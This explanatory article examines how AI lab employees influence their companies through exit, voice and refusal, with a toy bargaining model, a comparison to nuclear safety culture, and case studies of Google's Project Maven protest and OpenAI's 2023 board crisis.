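# Whether AI researchers refuse to build harmful systems: employee dissent, resignations and company culture as influences on safety

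## How employees can affect what an AI company builds

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes object to what their employers make or who buys it. Since 2018, staff at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have petitioned against military contracts, resigned with public warnings, asked for a right to decline work and tried to form a union. All three companies run frontier labs, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Observers disagree about how much staff pressure achieves there. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, describes the labs' technical staff as society's "first line of defense and its last". Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, also wants these workers to act as a check on their employers, but observes that their resistance seems to have declined in recent years.

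### Exit, voice, loyalty and refusal

The usual terms for this subject come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which examines what people do when they think an organisation they belong to is getting worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or try to change the organisation from inside by argument, petition or protest, which he called voice. Managers can tell from a departure alone that something is wrong, but they learn what it is from a complaint.

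Hirschman's general rule was that people complain less when they can easily leave. In his example, a publicly funded school declines, and the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools. The school then loses the people who could have said where it was failing. The same could happen at an AI lab. If the researchers most worried about safety resign first, those who remain will on average worry less, and fewer people will sign the next petition. Hirschman later wrote about a large exception to his rule. In East Germany in 1989, the flight of some citizens led others, who wanted to stay, to protest in the streets for change.

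Many researchers who resign from AI labs leave quietly for better jobs, but others resign in protest. The former head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team left in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril" (CNN, 2026). When another Anthropic researcher publicly resigned that September, two current employees openly confirmed parts of the warning, according to Fortune (2026).

Loyalty, the third term in Hirschman's title, is attachment to the organisation. He expected it to delay exit and encourage voice, since loyal members want to fix the organisation's problems. But he was thinking largely of customers. An employee's boss may treat a complaint as disloyal, in which case the loyal employee keeps quiet. Dan Farrell added a further response, neglect, in 1983. *Extending Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a study of employee dissent in the management of public lands, summarises neglect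 as staying and doing the bare minimum.

Employees can also stay in the job but openly refuse a particular piece of work. Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that staff at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, wanted an individual right to do this on moral grounds. They also planned "research strikes", in which they would stop working on core products such as the Gemini assistant. Later the same month, Google turned down their request for union recognition but offered talks, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*.

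Blanc (2021) argues in the journal *Economics & Philosophy* that companies should sometimes let employees refuse work that violates their deepest convictions, even though those employees are free to quit. She reasons from fairness that people who voluntarily join an organisation are obliged to follow its rules only if the rules benefit everyone. Employees want to protect their deepest convictions even in a hierarchy that exists for efficiency, so she concludes that both sides do better when employees obey but can claim exemptions than when they must obey or leave. Blanc would grant an exemption only if the employee could not have foreseen the objectionable work and the exemption would not cost the firm much.

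The first condition favours a researcher who joined a lab before it sold anything to an army over one who joined afterwards. The cost condition is awkward for anyone who hopes that refusal will restrain a company. A refusal that easily meets this condition is easy to justify on Blanc's terms, but it puts little pressure on the employer. The employer can hand the task to someone else, so the project may continue unchanged even though the researcher has avoided taking part in it.

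### Why AI researchers may have unusual leverage

Employee pressure depends on leverage, the cost that employees can credibly impose on a company that ignores them. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, used a two-part definition of bargaining power from labour research: the ability to impose costs on the other side when talks fail, and the ability to avoid or absorb one's own. He thought AI researchers were well placed on both counts. Their employers could not easily replace them or operate with only a few staff, and the products needed constant upkeep. Companies that sell to the public also had to worry about bad publicity, unlike pure defence contractors. The researchers had savings and could find similarly paid work elsewhere.

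Belfield quotes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who in 2019 advised researchers to "vote with their feet" if they disliked what a company did, because researchers were in short supply. In a small British survey that Belfield also cites, 16% of people working in AI had already left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers generally.

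How scarce AI talent is depends on whom one counts. Estimates of the whole talent pool around 2019 ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000 people. The number at the top of the field is far smaller. The Brookings essay, written by an investor, relays one AI technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though it acknowledges that the number has grown. Pay is firmer evidence of scarcity, with standout researchers receiving packages of $5 million a year or more.

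AI companies compete hard for researchers. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes labs hiring from one another within a small pool, and reports that in July 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Such departures can interrupt projects and unsettle colleagues, so employers have reason to take a threat to leave seriously. A job offer from a rival makes leaving easier for the researcher and more damaging to the employer. However, leaving does less to keep a harmful system from being built if the rival then takes on the same work.

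Employees can have leverage whether or not they are pushing for caution. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, and staff got him reinstated by threatening to leave en masse.

### What works against it

Equity is the most obvious thing tying employees to an AI company, because they are paid partly in shares and lose the unvested portion if they leave before a set date. Axios reported that in the summer of 2026 some researchers wanted equity in Anthropic or OpenAI before a possible public offering. A person waiting for such a payout has a strong reason not to quarrel with management. In principle the payout should later free people to speak, but a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers told Axios that even engineers with a lot of equity often worry about losing their security.

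Some researchers also risk losing their right to live in the country. A foreign employee whose visa depends on the employer must find another sponsor soon after losing the job, or leave. This may be easy for a prominent researcher with several offers but hard for a junior engineer. For someone who would struggle to find a sponsor, open dissent that could end in dismissal is far riskier than quietly changing jobs.

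Contracts can limit what staff say about a company even after they leave. Belfield pointed to the wide use of non-disclosure agreements, which require employees to keep company information confidential. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI also had staff sign non-disparagement agreements, which bar them from criticising the company at all. Both kinds of contract make it harder for employees to speak out publicly, which is the kind of pressure a consumer company is most vulnerable to.

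Replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the work a person declines, affects employees' bargaining power as well as their individual decisions of conscience. A company loses little when it can fill the gap. Belfield expected universities to train many more AI specialists, which would weaken researchers' bargaining position unless demand grew as fast. The Brookings essay acknowledges that employees who leave are replaced, though often by people with similar ideas. It also acknowledges that leaders control the budgets for training runs, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and that perhaps no single employee can stop a release. By 2026, current and former Google employees were telling Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had eroded their power. According to Axios, some researchers feared they would lose more power as AI systems take over more of the work of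 improving AI.

### An illustration in numbers

A simple model puts these forces on two sides of a scale. It is an illustration, and nobody has estimated its quantities for a real company. For each employee who might leave, let *p* be the probability that this person will go because of the disputed project, and *c* the cost to the company of the loss. Let *V* be the value of the project, and *G* any further penalty that the customer can impose on a company that says no. The company gives way to its staff when

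p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ > V + G

Suppose a contract is worth $100 million. A hundred ordinary engineers object, each with a 10% chance of leaving, and replacing one costs $1 million. Three senior researchers also object, each with a 50% chance of leaving, and each departure would cost the company $200 million by setting back its main model.

| Who objects | Expected loss from departures | Value of project plus penalty | Company's decision |
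|---|---|---|---|
| 100 engineers | 100 × 0.10 × $1m = $10m | $100m | Goes ahead |
| 3 senior researchers | 3 × 0.50 × $200m = $300m | $100m | Gives way |
| Both groups, with a government threat of $400m | $310m | $100m + $400m = $500m | Goes ahead |

Even if all hundred engineers resigned, the loss would only equal the value of the contract. The expected loss from the three researchers would exceed that value if each had more than a one-in-six chance of leaving.

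The last row adds a government customer that threatens to cut the company off from other business. The threat raises what the company would lose by refusing from $100 million to $500 million. Even with the engineers' $10 million counted in, each of the three would have to be about 82% likely to leave to change the decision. Governments do make such threats. Nolan reports that when Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for any lawful purpose, the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a "supply chain risk".

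The company's decision depends heavily on whether it believes the threats it hears. If its leaders think the government is only half likely to act, the expected penalty falls to $200 million and the total to $300 million. Losing the three researchers would then exactly match that total, and the engineers' $10 million would push the loss above it. A petition can have a similar effect without any resignations if it persuades managers that *p* is higher than they had thought. A DeepMind researcher described leverage to Nolan in similar terms, saying that it had never been very direct and worked by making controversial projects cost more than they were worth.

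The formula leaves out several factors. Departures are not independent, since one admired colleague's exit may lead others to leave. Leaders may agree with the objectors, or they may be glad to see a persistent critic go, in which case *c* is negative. The same formula applies to refusal, but with smaller numbers, because the company loses only one person's work on one project.

### Safety culture

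The model assumes that staff and leaders want different things. In some organisations, a worried employee needs no leverage because managers want to hear about dangers and act on them. This is called safety culture, the shared habits and incentives that determine whether people raise safety concerns and whether anyone listens and acts.

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. A group of experts who advised the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in their report on the review of the 1986 Chernobyl accident, but left its meaning vague. The group's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensures that safety issues at nuclear plants receive "the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority. It consists of a framework that management must build and the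 response of the staff who work within it. Over the following decade the idea spread to many other industries. The IAEA (2002) explained that engineered safeguards and formal management systems are essential, but that an organisation must also win its workforce's commitment.

The 1991 report assigns most of the responsibility to leaders, and its advice applies readily to an AI lab. It recommends that safety override production and project schedules where necessary, and that a plant have enough experienced staff to work without undue haste. A lab following the same advice would postpone a launch if the safety tests were unfinished. The report also warns against rewarding output alone. Equity makes that hard to avoid at an AI company, since every employee who holds shares gains when the company's value rises and may lose when a cautious delay lets a rival get ahead.

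Hiring and promotion help determine who will be in a position to object. The nuclear advisers wanted senior managers to check that attitudes to safety counted in both. The Brookings essay describes a temptation at some AI labs to hire only "true believers" who will criticise less. Pay can also skew who joins. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had expressed concern about recruits who came for the pay and not the mission.

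Staff also watch what happens to people who speak up. The IAEA's advisers accepted that managers must discipline gross negligence, but said they should never punish in a way that teaches people to hide errors. As an example of good practice, they described managers who, when a plant restart is running late for safety reasons, talk with the staff who are worried about the delay and make plain that safety comes first. An AI researcher who sees a colleague sidelined after questioning a release concludes that safety does not come first, whatever principles the company has published.

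The advisers expected every organisation to answer their list with "But this is what we do already", so they asked for tangible evidence. nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture* quotes the organisational theorist Edgar Schein, who suggested looking for such evidence by finding places where actual practice conflicts with stated values, then working out what drives the practice. AI companies publish many stated values that could be examined this way.

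The nuclear comparison has limits. Nuclear operators answer to regulators with legal powers, and the 1991 report treats legislation as the foundation for everything else. Nuclear safety culture is also about preventing accidents, while much of the dissent at AI companies is about systems that would work exactly as the customer intends, in a weapon or a surveillance programme. A company could have an excellent safety culture in the nuclear sense and still sell such systems.

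### Four questions for each case

It is easy to credit staff with too much whenever a company changes course after a protest. Four questions help to test the claim.

A staff demand to cancel one contract is easier to meet, and easier to check, than a demand for more caution. Some protests ask for a say in future decisions, such as an ethics body or a seat on the board, and a company can grant that without changing the project staff object to.

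Employee pressure can lead to an announcement, a cancelled contract or a new written rule, which are different results. A company may also drop a project's name and continue similar work elsewhere.

The hardest question to answer is whether the company would have changed course without the protest, because nobody can observe that case. Leaders may have had commercial or legal reasons to retreat, or may have shared the objection from the start. Testimony from the people who made the decision helps, though executives may not want to admit that staff pressure forced it. A rival that faced the same choice with less employee protest can be a rough comparison.

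In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google abandoned Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, and published a commitment not to build AI for weapons. That commitment lasted until February 2025, when Google removed it from its website.

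## Google and Project Maven, 2018: a protest that worked, and how its result was undone

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Software would identify vehicles and other objects in up to 38 categories, and analysts could use it to track people as they came and went. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, by Conger and Cameron, made Google's part in the project public in March 2018. Google told them that its software only flagged images for a person to review and was for "non-offensive uses only".

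The Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, likewise reported that Maven's algorithms did not choose targets or order strikes, though they did help analysts narrow their search for potential targets. A former employee told the Center that when colleagues heard "drones" and "machine learning", they quickly thought of targeted killing.

Google had won its share of the work in September 2017 as a subcontractor to the Virginia company ECS Federal. The terms barred press releases unless both sides agreed. Google's sales staff hoped for much more business. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes Aileen Black of the defence sales team, who put Google's income at $15 million over 18 months and expected spending to reach $250 million a year. She also linked Maven to the Pentagon's wider move to cloud computing. She was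 apparently referring to the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, worth up to $10 billion.

### The protest

Early in 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a feature that keeps one customer's data on hardware physically separate from everyone else's. Google needed it to compete for sensitive military contracts, and the engineers did not want to help the government wage war. Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) draws on four current and former employees. One said Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, postponed the feature, while another person said the group got its scope reduced. The employees called this refusal a catalyst for the larger protest over Maven.

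Most staff outside the cloud division did not learn of Maven until February, five months after Google signed the contract. Engineer Liz Fong-Jones drew attention to it in an internal blog post, according to an account on the AI Now Institute's website, and the news spread on a mailing list. Meredith Whittaker, who led Google's Open Research Group, said that without internal dissent, "we would have crossed a significant line".

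In April about 3,000 employees signed an open letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. The number of signatories later passed 4,000, roughly 5% of full-time staff. They demanded that Google cancel Maven, and that it publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*). They warned that the project would irreparably damage Google's brand and its "ability to compete for talent".

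The signers also answered the argument that Microsoft and Amazon were taking part too. They wrote that this made the contract no less risky for Google, whose history, motto ("Don't Be Evil") and reach into billions of lives set it apart (Common Dreams, 2018).

By mid-May some employees were resigning, as Gray (2018) reported in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*, and about a dozen had left by June. One of them, the software developer Tyler Breisacher, told Bloomberg that managers had not communicated clearly about the contract or how the customer was using Google's software. More than 700 academics signed a separate letter supporting the protest.

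On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019. "And there will be no follow-on to Maven," she said, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Google would keep working on Maven for another nine months, which fell short of the cancellation the signers had demanded. The Intercept (2018) noted that the company had not promised to stay out of other military AI.

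The second demand also produced a partial concession. On 7 June Google published a set of AI Principles that listed four kinds of application it would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms";
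- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Google added that it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue. The list may not have excluded Maven. Software that labels objects for an analyst is arguably not a weapon, and Google could have claimed that drone surveillance in a war zone stays within accepted norms. Google also warned on its principles page that the list "may evolve", and it gave staff no formal say over changes.

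In October Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI as well.

### Why Google gave way

At the June meeting, Greene said that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) quotes this from a Gizmodo report, which relied on three sources who described the meeting. Her remark is strong evidence of why Google decided not to renew the contract, because she was the executive who announced that decision. But "backlash" covers hostile newspapers and academics as well as staff.

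Google would more likely have stayed in Project Maven if the decision had been purely commercial, because the business case had not obviously weakened. Its sales staff had expected the programme to grow, and the Pentagon allocated another $100 million to it one month after the disclosure.

Google gave up little, however, by agreeing to let the contract expire, and it did not have to break the contract to do so. Greene had told staff that it was worth "only" $9 million, a figure she later admitted was wrong, but even $15 million was little to a company of Google's size. The contract was valuable mainly for the larger ones that might follow, and Google was not well placed to win those. Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018) describes Google as a long shot for JEDI even before the protests, because it had less experience than its rivals with the older systems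 that large agencies use. Google also seems to have faced no government threat in 2018 like the one Anthropic would face in 2026.

Bad publicity is the most plausible rival explanation. In September 2017, months before the protest, Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist at Google Cloud, had warned colleagues that the contract was "red meat to the media". But much of the bad publicity came from inside the company. Employees had discussed Maven on a mailing list the week before Gizmodo reported it, and The Intercept published the leaked sales emails the day before Greene's announcement. Greene later explained that she had delayed correcting the $9 million figure because the correction would leak and start another "press cycle". Staff anger and press coverage intensified each other, so it makes little sense to credit either one alone for Google's decision.

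The evidence that Google feared losing researchers is weaker. The dozen or so employees who resigned were about one in 7,000. Their departures could have worried managers only as a sign of what employees who were harder to replace might do next, or of how recruits might react. Belfield attributes the successes of this period partly to the scarcity of AI talent, and the signers raised the same point, but Greene spoke of the backlash, not recruitment, in the remarks that Gizmodo reported.

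Some of Google's leaders also partly agreed with the protesters. Jeff Dean, its AI chief, supported selling services such as Gmail to the military but had reservations about AI for autonomous weapons. This partial agreement may have made it easier for Google to rule out weapons while continuing other military work.

Clarifai, a New York AI company that also worked on Maven, offers a rough comparison. In January 2019 Liz O'Sullivan, an employee, wrote to its chief executive on behalf of a group of colleagues, asking whether their technology would go into weapons and urging him to commit to ethical measures. He later told staff that Clarifai would probably provide technology for autonomous weapons, and she quit the next day, according to *At Amazon, Google, and More, Big Tech Employees Are Speaking Out* (Maldonado, 2019). Clarifai had neither thousands of objectors nor a famous consumer brand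 to protect, which suggests that the scale and visibility of the Google protest mattered, though the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

Google would very likely have kept Maven if its staff had not protested. The evidence that protest also led Google to withdraw from JEDI is weaker. Fortune (2018) reported that Google withdrew because the Pentagon insisted on giving the whole contract to one company and because Google could not be sure that the work would fit its principles. Other bidders shared the first objection, which had nothing to do with ethics. The Pentagon later cancelled JEDI and divided the work among several companies under a $9 billion replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. Google took a share of it in 2022, while its 2018 principles were still in force, which suggests that the terms of JEDI had mattered more than the principles.

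The nine engineers may have affected the JEDI bid more directly than the petition did. Amazon and Microsoft already had authorisations that Google lacked for holding sensitive government data, and Bloomberg reported that without an air gap Google might struggle to win parts of the contract. But the air gap was not very difficult to build, and Google could easily have found other engineers to build it.

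### Maven without Google

Google's withdrawal did not end Maven. Clarifai was also working on the project, and Amazon's cloud division handled some of its computing. In March 2019 Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff in an email that another technology company would take over Google's work on the image-recognition software. He did not name the company, but wrote that it would use Google's ordinary cloud-computing service for some of the work. The Intercept (2019), which obtained the email, also reported that Google's internal ethics review had approved the new supplier.

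In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, Maven, by then a Palantir system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). In their 2018 letter, Google's employees had listed Palantir first among the defence companies whose ranks they did not want Google to join.

If the aim was to stop the Pentagon from using AI to analyse drone footage, the protest failed, because the military hired someone else to do the work. Google's departure may have delayed the work or made it worse for a time, but there is no public measure of either effect. It is also unclear whether a delay would have saved lives, since Google's engineers might have built more accurate software than their replacements did, or software that made strikes easier to order.

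The signers, though, had asked only that their own company stay out of what they called "the business of war", whatever its rivals did. They got much of what they wanted, but only for several years. Nolan (2026) writes in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the backlash left Google wary of any project to help the US defence industry. Belfield judged in 2020 that such activism had temporarily paused, and perhaps lastingly complicated, relations between the US military and technology companies.

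### How the concession eroded

The organisers saw early that they would have to defend their win. In a celebratory email after Greene's announcement, they told the signers to make sure staff were not "cut out of the process" of governing the new principles. By August employees were protesting again, this time against Dragonfly, a secret project to build a censored search engine for China. Two of them complained that opposing one bad project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

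*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 cases in which people had challenged the makers or users of AI systems, and concluded that success is often partial, reversible or limited in scope. It advises campaigners to treat getting a concession implemented as a separate stage, which needs sustained pressure after the first victory. Such pressure became harder to organise at Google.

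Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that the company learned from the episode and started "to crack down on internal communication". By her account, it closed its internal social network and many internal mailing lists, the kinds of channel through which staff had discovered Maven. Without them, employees could still object to a contract, but would have more trouble finding out about it and reaching several thousand sympathetic colleagues. Nolan is a single critic who had left the company, and Google may have had other reasons for closing the channels. But Greene's complaint in 2018 about a "climate of leaks" shows that executives were already worried about what staff passed to the press.

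In April 2024 Google dismissed employees after sit-ins over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government. Employees had campaigned against the contract since 2021, and some held the sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Google dismissed 28 people within days and more the following week, about 50 in all by the organisers' count. It said everyone it dismissed had taken part in disruption, while the organisers said some had only been bystanders.

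Occupying an office is more disruptive than signing a letter, and most employers would punish it more readily, so the dismissals do not prove that Google would have fired the 2018 signers. But employees thinking of opposing the next contract now had a reason to fear for their jobs, and Google kept Nimbus.

Google's written promise was the last result of the protest to be undone. Tiku and De Vynck (2025) report in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* that the four exclusions were still on Google's website on 30 January 2025. Google removed them on 4 February. Two executives signed the explanation, including Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who had once advised researchers to vote with their feet.

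Google's *Responsible AI* gave several reasons for dropping the list. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people used, and governments and international bodies had since published their own frameworks. The post also cited a global competition for AI leadership, arguing that democracies should lead and that companies that shared democratic values should work with governments on AI that "supports national security". In place of the list, Google promised to weigh each project's benefits against its risks and to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

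The first reason only partly explains the deletion. A company that sells a general-purpose model to a large customer cannot easily foresee or check every use. But the old rule on weapons covered only technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to cause or directly facilitate injury, so Google could have sold general-purpose models to the military without deleting it. The national security argument explains the deletion better, because a company that believes democracies need its help to stay ahead militarily has a reason to keep the option of weapons work. That argument was not new, though. In 2018 the Pentagon's own advisers were already comparing the race for military AI to the race for nuclear weapons, and Google adopted the ban anyway.

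Google's position had changed, because it now had a share of the Pentagon's main cloud contract and, since January, a new administration to deal with. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that the revision came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. No Tech for Apartheid's *Google Goes Mask-Off* (2025), a statement from the workers' campaign against Nimbus, ties the change to Google's decision to cut its diversity programmes at around the same time. According to the campaign, Google's head of personnel told staff that the cuts would protect government contracts from "risk". The remark was about diversity programmes, not weapons, so it is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that managers were thinking about what their government customers wanted.

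Google's defence business has grown since then. By 2026 it had made its Gemini models available to 3 million Pentagon personnel, according to The Next Web. That spring, Google agreed to let the military use the models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". It had no published ban on weapons work at the time that might have prevented the agreement.

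## OpenAI, November 2023: employees who sided with their chief executive against the board

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because it no longer trusted him. Then 97% of employees threatened to leave unless the board brought him back, and within two days they overturned its decision. By comparison, about 5% of Google's full-time staff signed the Maven letter. No other staff at a frontier lab have shown as much leverage as OpenAI's employees, who used it to defeat the board responsible for keeping the company to its mission.

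### A board without shareholders

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money, but the nonprofit's board kept control of it and could dismiss its chief executive. According to Fortune (2023), investors had to accept, as employees already did, that OpenAI's founding charter "always comes first".

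In most companies, shareholders elect the directors and can replace them. OpenAI's investors had no such power, even though Microsoft had pledged up to $13 billion. Most directors were independent and held no equity, as OpenAI (2023) stressed when it announced Altman's departure, so they would lose no money if they slowed the company down. Employees would lose money, and nothing in this structure protected the board from pressure by them.

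### From dismissal to reinstatement

On Friday 17 November, four directors removed Altman as chief executive and Greg Brockman, his co-founder, as chairman. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its oversight, but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman quit within hours, and three senior researchers followed.

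On Saturday night, most employees publicly backed Altman and Brockman, and Murati joined them, according to SemiAnalysis. That weekend the directors also considered a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had opposed the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks soon ended after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

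Altman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate his return. The board refused to reinstate him, and that night it appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as the new interim chief executive. Microsoft then promised to hire Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to join them.

The staff letter appeared on Monday 20 November with about 500 signatures and had more than 700 by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to people with direct knowledge of the matter quoted in *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. The signers threatened to join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed too, after apologising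 for his part in the dismissal.

By Wednesday 22 November, Altman was chief executive again. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers also joined. Altman did not immediately regain his board seat, and he agreed to an investigation into his conduct.

### Why the threat worked

Several of the people involved later testified in *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in spring 2026. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a rival company, had accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its nonprofit mission. California Insider reported Toner's testimony that Microsoft's offer to hire all of OpenAI's employees "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue that mission.

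Microsoft's offer meant that OpenAI's researchers could resign together and continue their work as a team, instead of scattering among many employers. The directors could have kept control of OpenAI but lost most of its researchers to a company where the nonprofit had no authority. Dismissing Altman would then have done little to slow the work, and would have moved it to a company with no duty to put the charter first.

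According to The American Bazaar, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the company had done the legal work for a new subsidiary within 24 hours of the dismissal, and that it estimated that hiring Altman and his colleagues would cost nearly $25 billion. That would average about $32 million for each of the 770 employees, although the most senior would presumably have received far more. Nadella also wanted to keep the group from going to Google or to Musk, and told the court "We wanted to hang on to the band" (Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*).

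Many signers may have been bluffing. In December, Business Insider reported that most employees did not want to work for Microsoft, according to Wccftech. The letter did not commit anyone to leaving, since it warned only that the signers "may choose to" leave. The directors were at first ready to test the threat, according to The Irish Times. But they could not know how many people meant it, and if they guessed wrong, the company could have been left with almost no staff.

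Investors were also pressing for Altman's return, and some explored legal action. But their campaign had started by Saturday, and the board still appointed Shear on Sunday. The board gave way only after nearly the whole staff had signed. This sequence suggests that the employees were decisive, though Microsoft's offer made their threat much more believable.

### What one employee stood to lose

Employees of a private company cannot sell their shares on a stock exchange, so they usually have to wait for a tender offer, in which investors agree to buy shares from staff at a set price. The Information's *Thrive Capital to Lead OpenAI Tender Offer* reported that OpenAI's staff had sold some shares in about April 2023, at a company valuation of $27 billion, and that the next sale was planned at three times that valuation or more.

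That second sale, which valued the company at about $86 billion, was in its final stages when the board dismissed Altman. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell had told The Information that they expected the sale to fail or to go ahead at a lower price. The sale looked safe again by that night, once staff were working to bring Altman back. On Monday the buyers had still not wired the money, and Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" without him.

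Base salaries typically started at $300,000, with equity worth $2 million over four years, according to Best of AI's summary of the Business Insider report. Equity worth $2 million at the April valuation would be worth about $6.4 million ($2m × 86/27) at the price of the new sale, if its value rose in line with the company's. This estimate ignores tax, dilution and any limit on how much each person could sell.

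| Outcome | Vested half | Unvested half | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman returns and the sale closes | $3.2m, can be sold now | $3.2m | $6.4m | None |
| Sale fails and the valuation returns to $27 billion | $1m, with no buyer | $1m | $2m | $4.4m |
| Staff leave and OpenAI collapses | $0 | $0 | $0 | $6.4m |
| Employee moves to Microsoft, which matches everything | Replaced by Microsoft's promise | Replaced by Microsoft's promise | $6.4m | None, if Microsoft pays |

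The loss in the second row equals more than 14 years of base salary. Microsoft's promise to match pay was only verbal, and some employees doubted that the company would keep it. Altman's return was therefore the safest outcome for anyone with a large holding. After he came back, OpenAI completed the sale by February 2024, at a valuation of $86 billion (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024)).

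Equity also gives staff a financial stake in smaller decisions, such as whether to postpone a launch. If a postponement cut the $86 billion valuation by 10%, this employee would lose about $640,000, or two years' salary. If it prevented an accident, the employee would receive only a tiny part of the benefit, which would be spread across the public. Someone in this position can sincerely care about safety and still be slow to conclude that a profitable product is dangerous.

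Equity normally discourages people from leaving, but in November 2023 it had the opposite effect. If most of the staff went to Microsoft, shares in what remained of OpenAI would be worth little, so an employee would give up little by following them. Each new signature reduced what the next signer stood to lose. A researcher who resigns over an unsafe model gives up much more, because the colleagues who stay keep the shares valuable.

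### Why nearly everyone signed

Personal loyalty to Altman was one motive. He has said that he approves every hire, and under his leadership the staff had just had a year of enormous success with ChatGPT. Their public messages of support came two days before the letter. But people could want him back without trusting him. Murati had supplied many of the screenshots Sutskever used to argue to the board that Altman lied, and within days she was campaigning for his return. In testimony played at the trial, she described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

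The signers blamed the board's conduct, writing, "Your actions have made it obvious that you are incapable of overseeing OpenAI" (Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*). They had reason to be angry, since the directors had dismissed a successful chief executive without citing a single incident. Meanwhile, McCauley testified, directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling staff to say "There's been an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice (2026)). Employees who received those calls had no comparable account from the board.

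A remark by Toner probably made matters worse. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission. This was defensible in principle, because the charter took priority over the company. Sutskever said he could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but did not think OpenAI was in them. To an employee, Toner's remark could easily sound as though a director did not mind whether the company survived.

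Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* puts more weight on money, arguing that most employees preferred a conventional startup whose prospects would make their equity worth millions. The timing of the share sale fits this explanation but does not show what any particular signer was thinking. At the 2026 trial, Sutskever estimated his own stake at about $7 billion (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026)). He said under oath that he had not been worried that weekend about losing his equity.

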